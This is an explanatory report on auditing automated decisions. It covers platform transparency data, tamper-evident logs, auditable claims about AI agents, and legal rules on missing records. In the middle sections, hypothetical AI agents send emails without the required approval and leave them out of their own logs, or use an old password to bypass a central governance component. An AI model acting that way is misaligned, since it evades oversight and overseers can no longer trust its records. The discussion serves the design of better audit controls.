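Two records can have similar totals but use different definitions. YouTube's counts of restricted advertisements in its report and in the database differed by less than 2%, but the report showed a much higher share of automated decisions. Trujillo and colleagues measured the difference between the shares with Cohen's *h*, which is 0 for equal shares and about 3.14 at most. The result was 1.5, about the value for shares of 16% and 84%.

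The templates also require measures of how well moderation software works, including recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software finds. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements and 0.0015 for other content. The two figures probably measure different things. Taken literally, they would mean that YouTube's software finds nearly every rule-breaking advertisement but only three in every 2,000 other items that break the rules.

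Platforms have to break these measures down by language, but Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke them down by country. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content. A figure for Belgium mixes posts in Dutch, French and German, so it can't be compared with another platform's figure for French. Some platforms also used "GR" for Greece instead of the correct code, "EL", so a program that matches files by country could leave Greece out.

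X's median delay in submitting statements was about 31 days, and TikTok's was about 18. A reviewer who counts X's statements by the month they arrived will assign many decisions to the wrong month. The database records both the arrival date and the decision date, so she can avoid this by using the decision date, if the platform entered it correctly.

Changes in what researchers count can also create apparent trends. Trujillo and colleagues found it odd that Pinterest had submitted about two statements per user in late 2025, compared with half a statement per user when the database opened. But the earlier figure covered 100 days and the later one 184. The earlier study also divided by 124 million logged-in users, and the later one by 85 million "active recipients", a differently defined group. Pinterest's submissions per day still rose by about 52%, but this is much less than the fourfold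 rise in the per-user figures.

When a platform's reports and database entries disagreed, the researchers could not determine which was right. The causes might include mistakes, different readings of the law, or separate teams preparing the two sources. The researchers suspect separate teams in X's case because its reports were much better than its database entries. Comparing the two sources cannot detect a restriction that a platform leaves out of both.

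Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, especially of full and partial automation, and automatic checks on reports before publication. These checks would catch the wrong code for Greece, but not a platform that gives a permitted code its own meaning.

### Well-formed, adequate and true

Brandes's *Record Sufficiency*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, helps explain what such checks can achieve. Brandes calls a record *conformant*, or well-formed, if it has the required structure and its parts agree. To pass the sufficiency test described earlier, a record must also be *adequate*, with answers specific enough to use, and *true*.

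If the city required a reason for every refusal, "Refused under housing policy" would meet the requirement but be useless to the claimant. "Could not confirm residence at Flat 2, 14 Mill Road" is much more useful because she can reply that she never gave that address. That record is true only if it gives the official's actual reason, not something he typed because he couldn't continue without an entry. The decision can still be wrong when the record is adequate and true, but the mistake is easier to find.

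To see how much a computer can check, Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 altered copies, each with one defect. A schema validator, a program that compares a file with a formal description of its structure, rejected all 51 copies in which Brandes had deleted a required field. It accepted the other 113. Some of these had an empty field or lacked a field needed only for that type of decision, and others contained contradictions, such as a decision based on evidence that the record did not list.

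Brandes chose the number of defects of each kind, so these results don't show what share of defects a validator would catch in real records. But the validator did accept a record in which all 19 fields for answering a reviewer's questions were blank. Brandes also wrote stricter checks, which caught the remaining defects as intended, but they all accepted a false record that reported a disagreement between reviewers as a unanimous decision.

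Discovering that falsehood would require a second source, such as the log of the software the reviewers used. Inconsistent records make comparing sources less useful, because a false entry will not stand out if the sources constantly disagree for reasons nobody can establish.

Brandes also proposed ten questions that a decision record should answer, and used them to grade the Transparency Database's format, which has 35 fields, and, separately, the sample of 25 real statements mentioned earlier.

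| Question | Can the format answer it? | Statements that answer it fully, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Partly | 7 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Yes | 7 |
| Who or what decided? | Yes | 25 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | Yes | 25 |
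| What does the result not establish? | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for the result to hold? | No | 1 |
| Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | No | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | No | 0 |

The format covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. Platforms did not always use the fields they had well. Brandes adopted a stricter standard partway through, which reduced the number of platforms that explained clearly enough how the item broke the rule from seven to one. That platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use.

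A language model assigned these grades, and Brandes checked them. No independent person has repeated the work, and 23 of the 25 statements came from one day, so the counts are better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

The final row also needs some care because platforms must tell users how to seek redress, but the database has no field for this information. A user may therefore have received it even though it is missing from the public record of the same decision.

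Some platforms clearly filled in required fields just to get a statement accepted. One entered "VIDE", French for "empty", as the facts behind its decision. Another admitted its team didn't know the date of the content and had copied the date of the decision to upload the statement. In two other statements, the content seemed to date from the day after the platform acted on it or submitted the statement. Brandes suggests that time zone differences may explain this, since the dates don't specify a time zone.

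### Lists of the systems in use

Comparing public bodies also requires knowing which of them use software to make decisions. In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four said they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them.

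Those 19 agencies may not have concealed anything, because an agency can have the authority to automate decisions without using it. The Commissioner's office found outside evidence that two of them did automate decisions. One had stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, but its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could still be true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI. The office therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation they use, from simple calculators to machine learning, and list the decisions they use it for.

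From 10 December 2026, Australian agencies and other organisations covered by the privacy law must describe in their privacy policies any significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially shapes, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. The government is also developing a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

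Britain has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools. In February 2026, an MP or peer asked whether the technology department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the standard and said that the Government Digital Service was implementing it (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

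The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the standard as mandatory for government departments and for arm's-length bodies that serve or deal with the public, and recommended for other public bodies. A city council could therefore use software to score housing-benefit claims without publishing a record. Departments only have to publish records of tools that deal directly with the public or have a "significant influence" on decisions affecting the public, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. Two departments with the same tool could disagree about whether its influence is significant, much as New York's employers can decide that their hiring software only advises them.

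The number of published records has grown. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, counted 59 systems in an undated article. By August 2026, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* had collected 136 records from 73 public bodies. As with New York City's inventory, a higher count doesn't show how many tools are missing.

A change in reporting rules can look like a surge in use. American agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. NASA's count went from 18 to 425. Its spokeswoman said that NASA's use had not changed much, but that it had started including research projects after the reporting requirements changed. Without NASA in either year, the increase was about 50%, and some of that may also be due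 to better reporting. The Department of Energy's count rose in 2023 after a similar clarification about research, then fell the following year.

Inventories can also miss software that an agency relies on but does not run itself. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) found that New York State's list omitted the Office of Children and Family Services, although the office had publicised a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers. The list also omitted chatbots in at least seven county social services departments, which work closely with a state agency. Someone who compared New York with a state that counted contractors and counties would find less AI in New York, even if both states used the same amount.

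Public descriptions of AI use also change over time, so a reviewer needs the version from the date of the decision. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, and 112 of the 126 on the official list had done so by June 2026. ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*, an independent tracker, saves a copy of each statement every day. It had recorded 436 changes since November 2025, including 31 to one museum's statement.

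## Why a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete

The tracker of Australian AI statements keeps daily copies that agencies cannot edit, so it can show that an agency changed its wording. Engineers protect event logs in a similar way by linking the entries with fingerprints, so that later changes leave a mismatch. Some also give a fingerprint to an outsider. Engineers call such a log *tamper-evident*. This protects the log's integrity, but an event that nobody entered leaves no mismatch, so a log can pass every check and still be incomplete.

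### How a hash chain works

Each fingerprint is a hash, and with a good hash function nobody can find two texts that share one. In a *hash chain*, the system computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

Suppose the city's log of the Mill Road refusal has four entries. Real fingerprints are much longer than these invented ones.

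| Entry | Event | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March, 10:40: model 3.2 scores the claim at 74 | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 3 March, 10:41: official 417 opens the claim | 3f9a | c07e |
| 3 | 3 March, 10:43: official 417 confirms the refusal | c07e | 81d4 |
| 4 | 4 March, 09:15: the system sends the refusal letter | 81d4 | 5b26 |

A reviewer checks the chain by recomputing the fingerprints in order and comparing them with the stored ones. Suppose someone changes the time of the refusal to 11:13, so that the official seems to have spent half an hour on the claim. Entry 3 no longer produces 81d4. If the person replaces 81d4 with the new fingerprint, the mismatch moves to entry 4, whose fingerprint the system computed from 81d4. Removing entry 2 also breaks the chain, because the fingerprint of entry 3 depends on c07e, which no remaining entry produces.

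But if someone cuts off entry 4, the other three still fit together. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its end missing looks like a complete but shorter log. Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 3 and recompute every fingerprint after it, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Using a secret key in the calculation would stop anyone without the key, but the city would have the key to its own log.

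Someone outside the city needs a *checkpoint* to catch these changes. A checkpoint is a copy of the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. Suppose the city sends "5b26, four entries" to an external auditor on the evening of 4 March. Suppose also that a manager had opened the claim at 10:42 on the day of the refusal, through an administrator account that the logging software does not cover.

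| What happens to the log | Does the chain alone expose it? | Does the auditor's checkpoint expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone removes entry 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cuts off entry 4 | No | Yes |
| Someone rewrites the whole chain on 5 March | No | Yes |
| Nobody enters the manager's visit | No | No |

The checkpoint would not help if the city had rewritten the log at noon on 4 March, because the auditor would have received the fingerprint of the false version. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for such a rewrite. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes a checkpoint on a public blockchain after every 100 events, for $2.30 per 100,000 events. In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to keep two versions of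 the log, with no false alarms. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the system's goals, because the system cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

A checkpoint is also too short to contain the log. With the four characters, the auditor could prove that the city had changed something but could not restore the original entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the parties need a separate arrangement for keeping the events and handing them over.

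A buyer should ask who holds the checkpoints of a supposedly tamper-evident log. The software in *BioFirewall* accepts an outside checkpoint, but its developers do not operate an outside store for checkpoints. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a log for AI-assisted work, leaves outside checkpoints to future work. Without them, its log exposes only the changes listed in the first two rows of the table.

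### Who controls the log

Early work on this problem focused mainly on intruders. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to protect logs on a computer that an attacker might later take over, such as an electronic wallet that contacts its bank only occasionally. The computer starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the current key to authenticate the entry, hashes that key to get the next one, and erases the old key.

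Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an attacker who takes over after entry 500 gets the key for entry 501 but cannot compute the earlier keys. He can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the deletion when it next receives the log. He also cannot hide that he has cut off the end of the log, because a finished log has an authenticated closing entry and he lacks the key to create one at an earlier position.

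An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, states that the attacker decides what goes into the log after the takeover. Cryptography also cannot prevent deletion. Preventing it requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. If the computer can stay connected to the trusted machine, Schneier and Kelsey would simply send each entry there as soon as the computer creates it.

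Their method protects what the computer recorded before the attack. But a city under review has controlled its own log since the first entry, so its reviewer may have no trustworthy early period to rely on. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) address this by treating whoever runs the log as untrusted throughout. After each event, the logger must sign a fingerprint of the whole log so far. The program that reported the event passes the signed fingerprint to auditors, who can later demand proof that the event is still in the log and that the current log extends the earlier one without changing it.

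With an ordinary hash chain, proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data. Crosby and Wallach reduce the proof to 3 KB by arranging the fingerprints in a tree, where each one covers the two below it.

Proving that the log is consistent over time matters because a dishonest city could keep two versions. It could show the claimant's lawyer a log in which the official opened the tenancy agreement, and the auditor one in which the official opened nothing. Each version would pass its own checks, so the lawyer and the auditor would discover the difference only by comparing fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach want auditors to exchange fingerprints, or the logger to publish them for everyone. They also stress that a log is not tamper-evident without regular auditing.

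Even this design relies on the reporting program to send events to the log correctly. Crosby and Wallach mention insiders who may want to perform "unlogged activities", and an auditor cannot demand proof about an event that no program reported.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades log integrity from 0 to 3. Logs with no protection get a 0, append-only and hash-chained logs fall in between, and logs with signed entries that outsiders can verify get a 3. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection, so many developers still need to add it. But the city's log could get a 3 and still have no record of the manager's visit.

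### Turning a promise into a claim that someone can check

Whether a log is good enough depends on what someone wants to prove with it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose AI agent summarises documents and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't check this because the firm hasn't specified which emails it means, what counts as approval or where the evidence is.

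Zhao and colleagues call a claim *auditable* once somebody has fixed four things:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that the auditor needs and can obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The rewritten claim for the firm is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a *grant*, a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

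The new claim is narrower than the original promise because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve several documents for one recipient together. A customer who had read only the original promise might be disappointed, but would at least now know what the firm was claiming.

Such a claim is *contradicted* if the records prove that an email it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every such email and each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. The third verdict is useful because auditors who have to choose between "passed" and "failed" may treat a gap as whichever they already suspect.

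### One log, two histories

Suppose the agent sent two emails in March, both with a valid grant, and logged them. In a second history, it also sent a third email without a grant and did not log it. The agent's log contains the same two entries in both histories, with the same fingerprints and signatures, but the claim that every email had a valid grant is true only in the first.

An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent had sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it hadn't, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A checkpoint of the agent's log would also be identical in both cases, so it does not help. Zhao and colleagues prove that no decision rule can avoid this problem if the agent could have broken the policy without changing any independent records the auditor reads.

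The proof assumes a simplified model in which the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave out actions, but never records an action it did not take. The independent writers, here the authorization server and the gateway that delivers the firm's email, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter their records. If one of these independent records contains an approval from someone's account, the model assumes that the account's owner gave it.

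Some of these assumptions may not hold in practice. People share passwords, and staff sometimes record work they have not done. If the agent's team could also invent entries, its log would be even weaker evidence that the firm had followed its policy. The independence of the other records also depends on whom the auditor suspects. In the example, other teams in the same firm run the server and the gateway, so their records are independent of the agent's developers but not of a chief executive who wants to hide something from a regulator.

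The argument also doesn't show that anybody left anything out. An auditor who has inspected the agent's software might reasonably believe that its log is complete. Like the worst-case limits on the city's error rate, "undecidable" describes what the records can rule out, and it may still be very likely that the log is complete.

As with the city's duplicate addresses, one authentic and accurate record can contradict a claim about every case. Supporting such a claim requires both authentic, accurate records and evidence that no case is missing from the log.

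An auditor may also need a complete record to disprove a claim, if the violation is that something is missing. To show that an email had no grant, the auditor needs to know that the server's log contains every grant that could have covered it. It would not matter if other emails were missing from the email log.

### Four emails in March

Zhao and colleagues apply the verdicts to invented records from the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway. The agent's log has a hash chain and a signature, but nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint.

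| Email | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | A person approved a grant three seconds before the agent logged the email; the recipient and attachment match in all three records | Met the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window but no grant; the gateway delivered the email; the server's log is complete and contains no grant for it | Broke the policy |
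| tx-31 | The agent's entry names no grant and lacks a reference number; the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account; the agent's log has no entry for it and the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

The agent's configuration could not have settled any of this. It allowed the agent to email any address and included an approval step, but it did not show what the agent had sent.

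The email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March. A user account had confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. This does not show that the user didn't want to send the email, or who is legally responsible.

The auditor has no such proof for tx-31, because the lost log may have contained a grant. Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting a violation would therefore be an error. They would report the lost log separately as a failure of record-keeping. A court may still have to decide which side the uncertainty should count against.

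The lost hour could also affect tx-23. The policy allows people to approve emails in advance, so if the hour fell before the agent sent tx-23, the missing log might have contained a grant for that email. Before treating the violation as proven, the auditor would have to rule this out, perhaps by checking how long grants last. Zhao and colleagues therefore make their verdict conditional on a complete server log for the period in which someone could have issued the grant.

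The fourth email is the clearest example of an intact log that may be incomplete. The agent's log passes its checks but lists only three of the four emails the gateway delivered. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that nobody logged, or the log may have dropped the entry. But a person could also have used the agent's account, in which case the email falls outside the claim and the agent's log is missing nothing. Settling this would have required the gateway to record which program sent the email.

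Even without tx-23, the claim would not be supported until the auditor had matched every March email in the gateway's log to a grant. Zhao and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real agents or measured how often auditors using it reach the right verdict.

### Comparing two records in both directions

Auditors of company accounts distinguish between checking that recorded events happened and checking that the record includes every event. A second record can help with both. For the first check, an auditor looks for each email from the agent's log in the gateway's record. The second check goes in the opposite direction, from the gateway's record to the agent's log. The first check alone would never have found the fourth email, which was missing from the agent's log.

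Suppose a separate company mails the city's refusal letters. Last year the city logged 4,000 refusals and the company mailed 4,012 letters, of which 3,990 match a logged refusal. The totals differ by only 12, but 32 cases need an explanation. For the ten logged refusals without a letter, the claimant may never have heard from the city, or the refusal may not have happened. For the 22 letters without a logged refusal, the log entry may be missing, or the city may have sent the letter by mistake.

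The auditor can also estimate how many refusals are missing from both records. If all 32 unmatched cases were real refusals and the two records had gaps independently of each other, the expected number would be 10 × 22 ÷ 3,990, or about 0.06. But the gaps may not be independent, because an official who wanted to hide a refusal would keep it out of the log and also avoid sending a letter. And if the city's logging software produces the list from which the company prints its letters, a refusal that the software misses would be missing from both records.

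*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes measuring coverage as the number of expected events that have a valid record, divided by the number of expected events. The number of expected events must come from a source other than the log. If it came from the agent's log, which records three emails, coverage would be 100%. The gateway counted four emails, so coverage is 75% if the agent sent all four. Even 100% coverage on an independent count would leave out any event that nobody expected.

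Working out which records to expect can take some care. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* that when a system refuses to carry out an action, the lack of a record of its result is not a gap. A missing result does not show, however, that the system refused the action. In the housing case, the city owes no refusal letter to a claimant who withdrew her claim, but the lack of a letter in her file doesn't prove that she withdrew it.

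Wu and colleagues also distinguish between ways a record can be absent. A reviewer may not have found it in the files she searched, or she may have established that it isn't in any file available to her. Neither finding shows that the record never arrived, because someone may have deleted it under a retention rule. If she hasn't searched everywhere, she should report the coverage as unknown, not as incomplete.

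They also distinguish between one attempt and all attempts. The city could hand over a complete record of how its software scored the claim at 10:40 and omit an earlier run that gave a different score. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, deal with a similar problem among researchers who run an experiment many times and publish the best result. Their software registers every run with an outside service, including failed and interrupted ones, so readers can see how many there were. They concede that researchers can still run experiments outside the software.

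The same limit applies to any pair of records. If the agent could send documents through a private web account as well as the firm's mail gateway, documents sent through the private account might appear in neither record. An exact match also can't show what the person who approved tx-19 understood. The three records would be the same whether that person read the document carefully or approved it out of habit.

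Even so, an independent record can expose much that the agent's own log cannot. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a log kept outside the software running an agent revealed omissions and fabrications that a hash chain on the software's own log did not.

### Evidence that is "complete by construction"

Some designs from 2026 are meant to prevent gaps entirely. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes audit records as "complete by construction". In this design, a central component rules on each action an agent proposes and creates one record for the decision. The systems that carry out the decision then add what they did to that record. An action goes ahead only if every system that has to enforce the decision confirms that it has done so.

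Tallam's claim is partly about how much each record contains. In many organisations, the network, the identity system and the database keep separate logs, and someone has to piece a decision together from all of them. A single record with the authority, the rule and the result would be an improvement, and would have helped the housing claimant. But a full record of each decision that reached the central component doesn't show that every action reached it.

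The central component can record every action only if the organisation closes every other route. An agent that still has an old database password could change a claim without asking the central component, and the change would not be recorded. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which concerns AI agents in financial firms, describes a similar guarantee based on numbered entries for each case. A missing number reveals a missing entry, but only for events that pass through the controlled path. An event outside that path never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

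A log can also lose an entry if the system acts before writing it and crashes in between. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on detecting intruders from computer logs, notes that even secure logging can lose events this way. It also found that 28 of 38 papers either assumed that the logs or the system capturing them could be trusted, or treated tampering with evidence as out of scope. Writing the entry before acting avoids the loss, but a crash may then leave an entry for something that never happened. Tallam's design creates a provisional record when it sends out its instructions, so a crash should leave a visibly unfinished record if the system has already stored it safely.

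Tallam also wants reviewers to be able to tell a missing record from an action that never took place. In tests on a thousand artificial workflows, a reviewer with only some of the records could still work out correct limits on what had happened. But these tests started with a full set of records and measured what a reviewer could infer from part of it, so they provide little evidence about whether a real agent could act without creating a record. Tallam leaves a test of the full system with live agents to future work.

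A narrow, closed system can fairly be called "complete by construction." The city could set up its benefits database to reject any change to a claim until an outside log had accepted the entry, and remove the administrator account that the manager used. An auditor could test this by trying to change a claim through every other route. The log would then cover all changes to claims in that database, but it would contain nothing about a meeting at which the manager told officials to confirm every high score.

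## How courts and regulators treat a missing record

An auditor who lacks a crucial record can call a claim undecidable and name what is missing. A judge usually can't stop there, because one side has to win. Courts therefore have rules about which side a missing record counts against, and these rules differ a great deal. Some hold a missing reason against the organisation that should have given it. In England and Wales, by contrast, prosecutors can rely on a computer's output unless someone casts doubt on it.

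### Reasons that date from the decision

Suppose the official's note on the Mill Road claim is "Could not confirm residence at Flat 2, 14 Mill Road". Eight months later, the city's lawyers realise that the register was wrong. They tell the court that the refusal was right anyway, because the tenancy agreement was unsigned.

If the city were a US federal agency, the court would normally ignore the new argument. Brandes borrows the idea of a sufficient record from this area of law and traces it through three Supreme Court decisions. In *Chenery* (1943), the Court held that judges must assess an agency's order by the grounds its record shows it acted on. *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) added that review should focus on the existing record, not a new one made for the court. If the agency's explanation is too thin to review, the court should get a fuller one from the agency.

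The third decision, *Regents* (2020), concerned the government's attempt to end a programme that gave protection from deportation to people who had come to the United States as children. Nine months after the government decided to end the programme, a new Secretary of Homeland Security gave further reasons. The Court allowed the department to elaborate on its original reasons but not to add new ones. It argued that this rule makes agencies accountable and saves the people who challenge them from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

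In the housing case, the official could explain that she failed to confirm the address because the claimant's form did not mention it. That would expand on her original reason, whereas the unsigned agreement would be a new one. Later reasons are also hard to trust because, as Brandes points out, a reader can't tell an accurate late record from a rationalisation. English courts take a similar approach. In *Ermakov*, a 1990s housing case, the Court of Appeal held that a council could use later evidence to clarify its reasons, but not normally to replace them.

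The EU's treaties require its institutions to state reasons for their decisions. According to Brandes, the EU's Court of Justice requires the statement to disclose the institution's reasoning clearly, and treats an inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. The court can therefore annul a decision that might have been justified.

### Whether the official should have checked the software

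English courts can also ask whether a public body found out enough before it decided. This duty to inquire comes from *Tameside*, a 1976 case about a newly elected council that wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out a plan to replace them, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. He had not informed himself properly, because he had not established whether the council could select pupils without the teachers.

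Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the duty should extend to an AI tool's suitability and reliability when the tool materially influences a decision. How much an authority must find out would depend on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the tool. Extending the duty in this way would fill a gap in British data protection law. Since February 2026, people have had specific rights to get information about and contest significant decisions based solely on automated processing. These rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, and the city would no doubt argue that the two minutes its official spent on the claim count as such involvement.

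The duty is not very demanding at present, because a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts whether this standard is sufficient for AI and suggests closer review where important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is sufficient, because when an authority depends on a tool, information about the tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision. This is still an academic argument, and a court might reject it.

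If courts allowed claims against a city for failing to check its software, a claimant would ask for the city's test results. A city that never asked its supplier about error rates would have none to show, and the missing record would be fairly good evidence that it failed to check. But a city that tested the software carefully and then lost the results would also have none to show.

### What a court can do about a gap

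Courts have several possible responses when a record is missing.

| Response | Effect in the housing case |
|---|---|
| Send the decision back | The city decides the claim again and gives proper reasons |
| Annul the decision | The refusal no longer stands, but the claimant may still have to prove her entitlement |
| Shift the burden of proof | The city loses unless it proves that the score was right |
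| Infer that the lost record was unfavourable | The court assumes, for example, that a deleted log showed that the official opened no documents |
| Presume that the system worked | The court accepts the score unless the claimant casts doubt on it |

When a court sends a decision back to an agency, the agency might change its reasons but not the result. After the Supreme Court rejected the agency's grounds in *Chenery*, the agency reached the same result on new grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

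The fourth response, an *adverse inference*, is harsher than shifting the burden of proof because the court assumes something about what the record contained. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure restricts this response for lost electronic information. Three conditions must hold before a court can act under the rule:

- The party should have preserved the information because a lawsuit had started or was foreseeable.
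- The party lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it.
- Nobody can restore the information or replace it through further disclosure.

If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting both sides present evidence about the loss. The court can presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against the party that lost it, only if it also finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The committee that drafted the rule explained that even gross negligence does not justify an adverse inference, because carelessly lost information could have helped either side.

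Suppose the city's supplier deleted its logs in May as a matter of routine, before anyone could have expected a lawsuit. The first condition fails, so the claimant gets nothing under this rule. The claimant's case is much stronger if a manager deleted the logs in November, the day after receiving her complaint. The rule also covers only information that once existed, so a city that logs nothing is safer under it than one that keeps a log and deletes it when a lawsuit is foreseeable.

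The EU has adopted a stricter approach for defective products. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Once an injured person has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, even without proof that the defendant meant to hide anything. The defendant can rebut this presumption.

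The directive would help someone injured by a faulty insulin pump, but not the housing claimant. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under it, and these are the usual harms of a wrong decision about a benefit, loan or job. The duty to disclose also concerns evidence that the defendant has, and it is less clear what a court should do when a manufacturer never recorded what its software did.

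### Explaining a score to the person it concerns

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract that would have cost her €10 a month, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked how the assessment worked. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the organisation responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result.

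The court held that a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that an organisation could instead explain how much different personal data would have changed the result. For the Mill Road claim, a useful explanation would be: "You scored 74 because we counted four addresses. With three, you would have scored 66, and the software would not have proposed a refusal." The city could write this only if it still had the prepared data, the model and the threshold from March.

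An organisation that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that information to the data protection regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The organisation can't simply refuse, which is what the New South Wales housing department did when its contractor held the algorithm.

The ruling concerns the General Data Protection Regulation's rules on solely automated decisions, and it does not bind British courts. Who must explain a decision can also depend on how organisations divide the work. In a 2023 case, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it. The scoring company can therefore be responsible for explaining a score that a lender buys and uses in this way.

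Data protection regulators can sometimes find a breach without inferring what a missing record contained. The regulation requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, so an organisation that cannot do so may be in breach even if it treated everyone properly.

### What the Post Office knew about Horizon

In the British Post Office case, people lost in court because they could not get the records. From 2000, the subpostmasters who ran branch post offices had to use Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal examined 42 of the convictions.

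Fujitsu held three kinds of record that could have shown whether money was really missing.

| Record | Contents | Disclosure to defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Audit data, known as ARQ data | What users entered in Horizon at the branch | Some defendants asked for it; the Post Office objected to the cost in at least one case |
| PEAKs | Reports of problems that the helpline had passed to Fujitsu's investigators | None that the court knew of in these 42 prosecutions |
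| Known Error Log | Higher-level entries on faults, based on the PEAKs | None that the court knew of in these 42 prosecutions |

The Post Office had a contractual right to all of this information, but the subpostmasters did not. When Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests for audit data the Post Office could make each year. The Post Office successfully prosecuted her in 2010.

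In 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled on a lawsuit brought on behalf of about 580 subpostmasters. He found 25 bugs that could have affected branch accounts, 22 of which had lasting effects. He called the audit data the best available evidence of what had happened on Horizon. The Post Office usually consulted management data instead, which he found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong. He also found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and that these would look like the subpostmaster's own.

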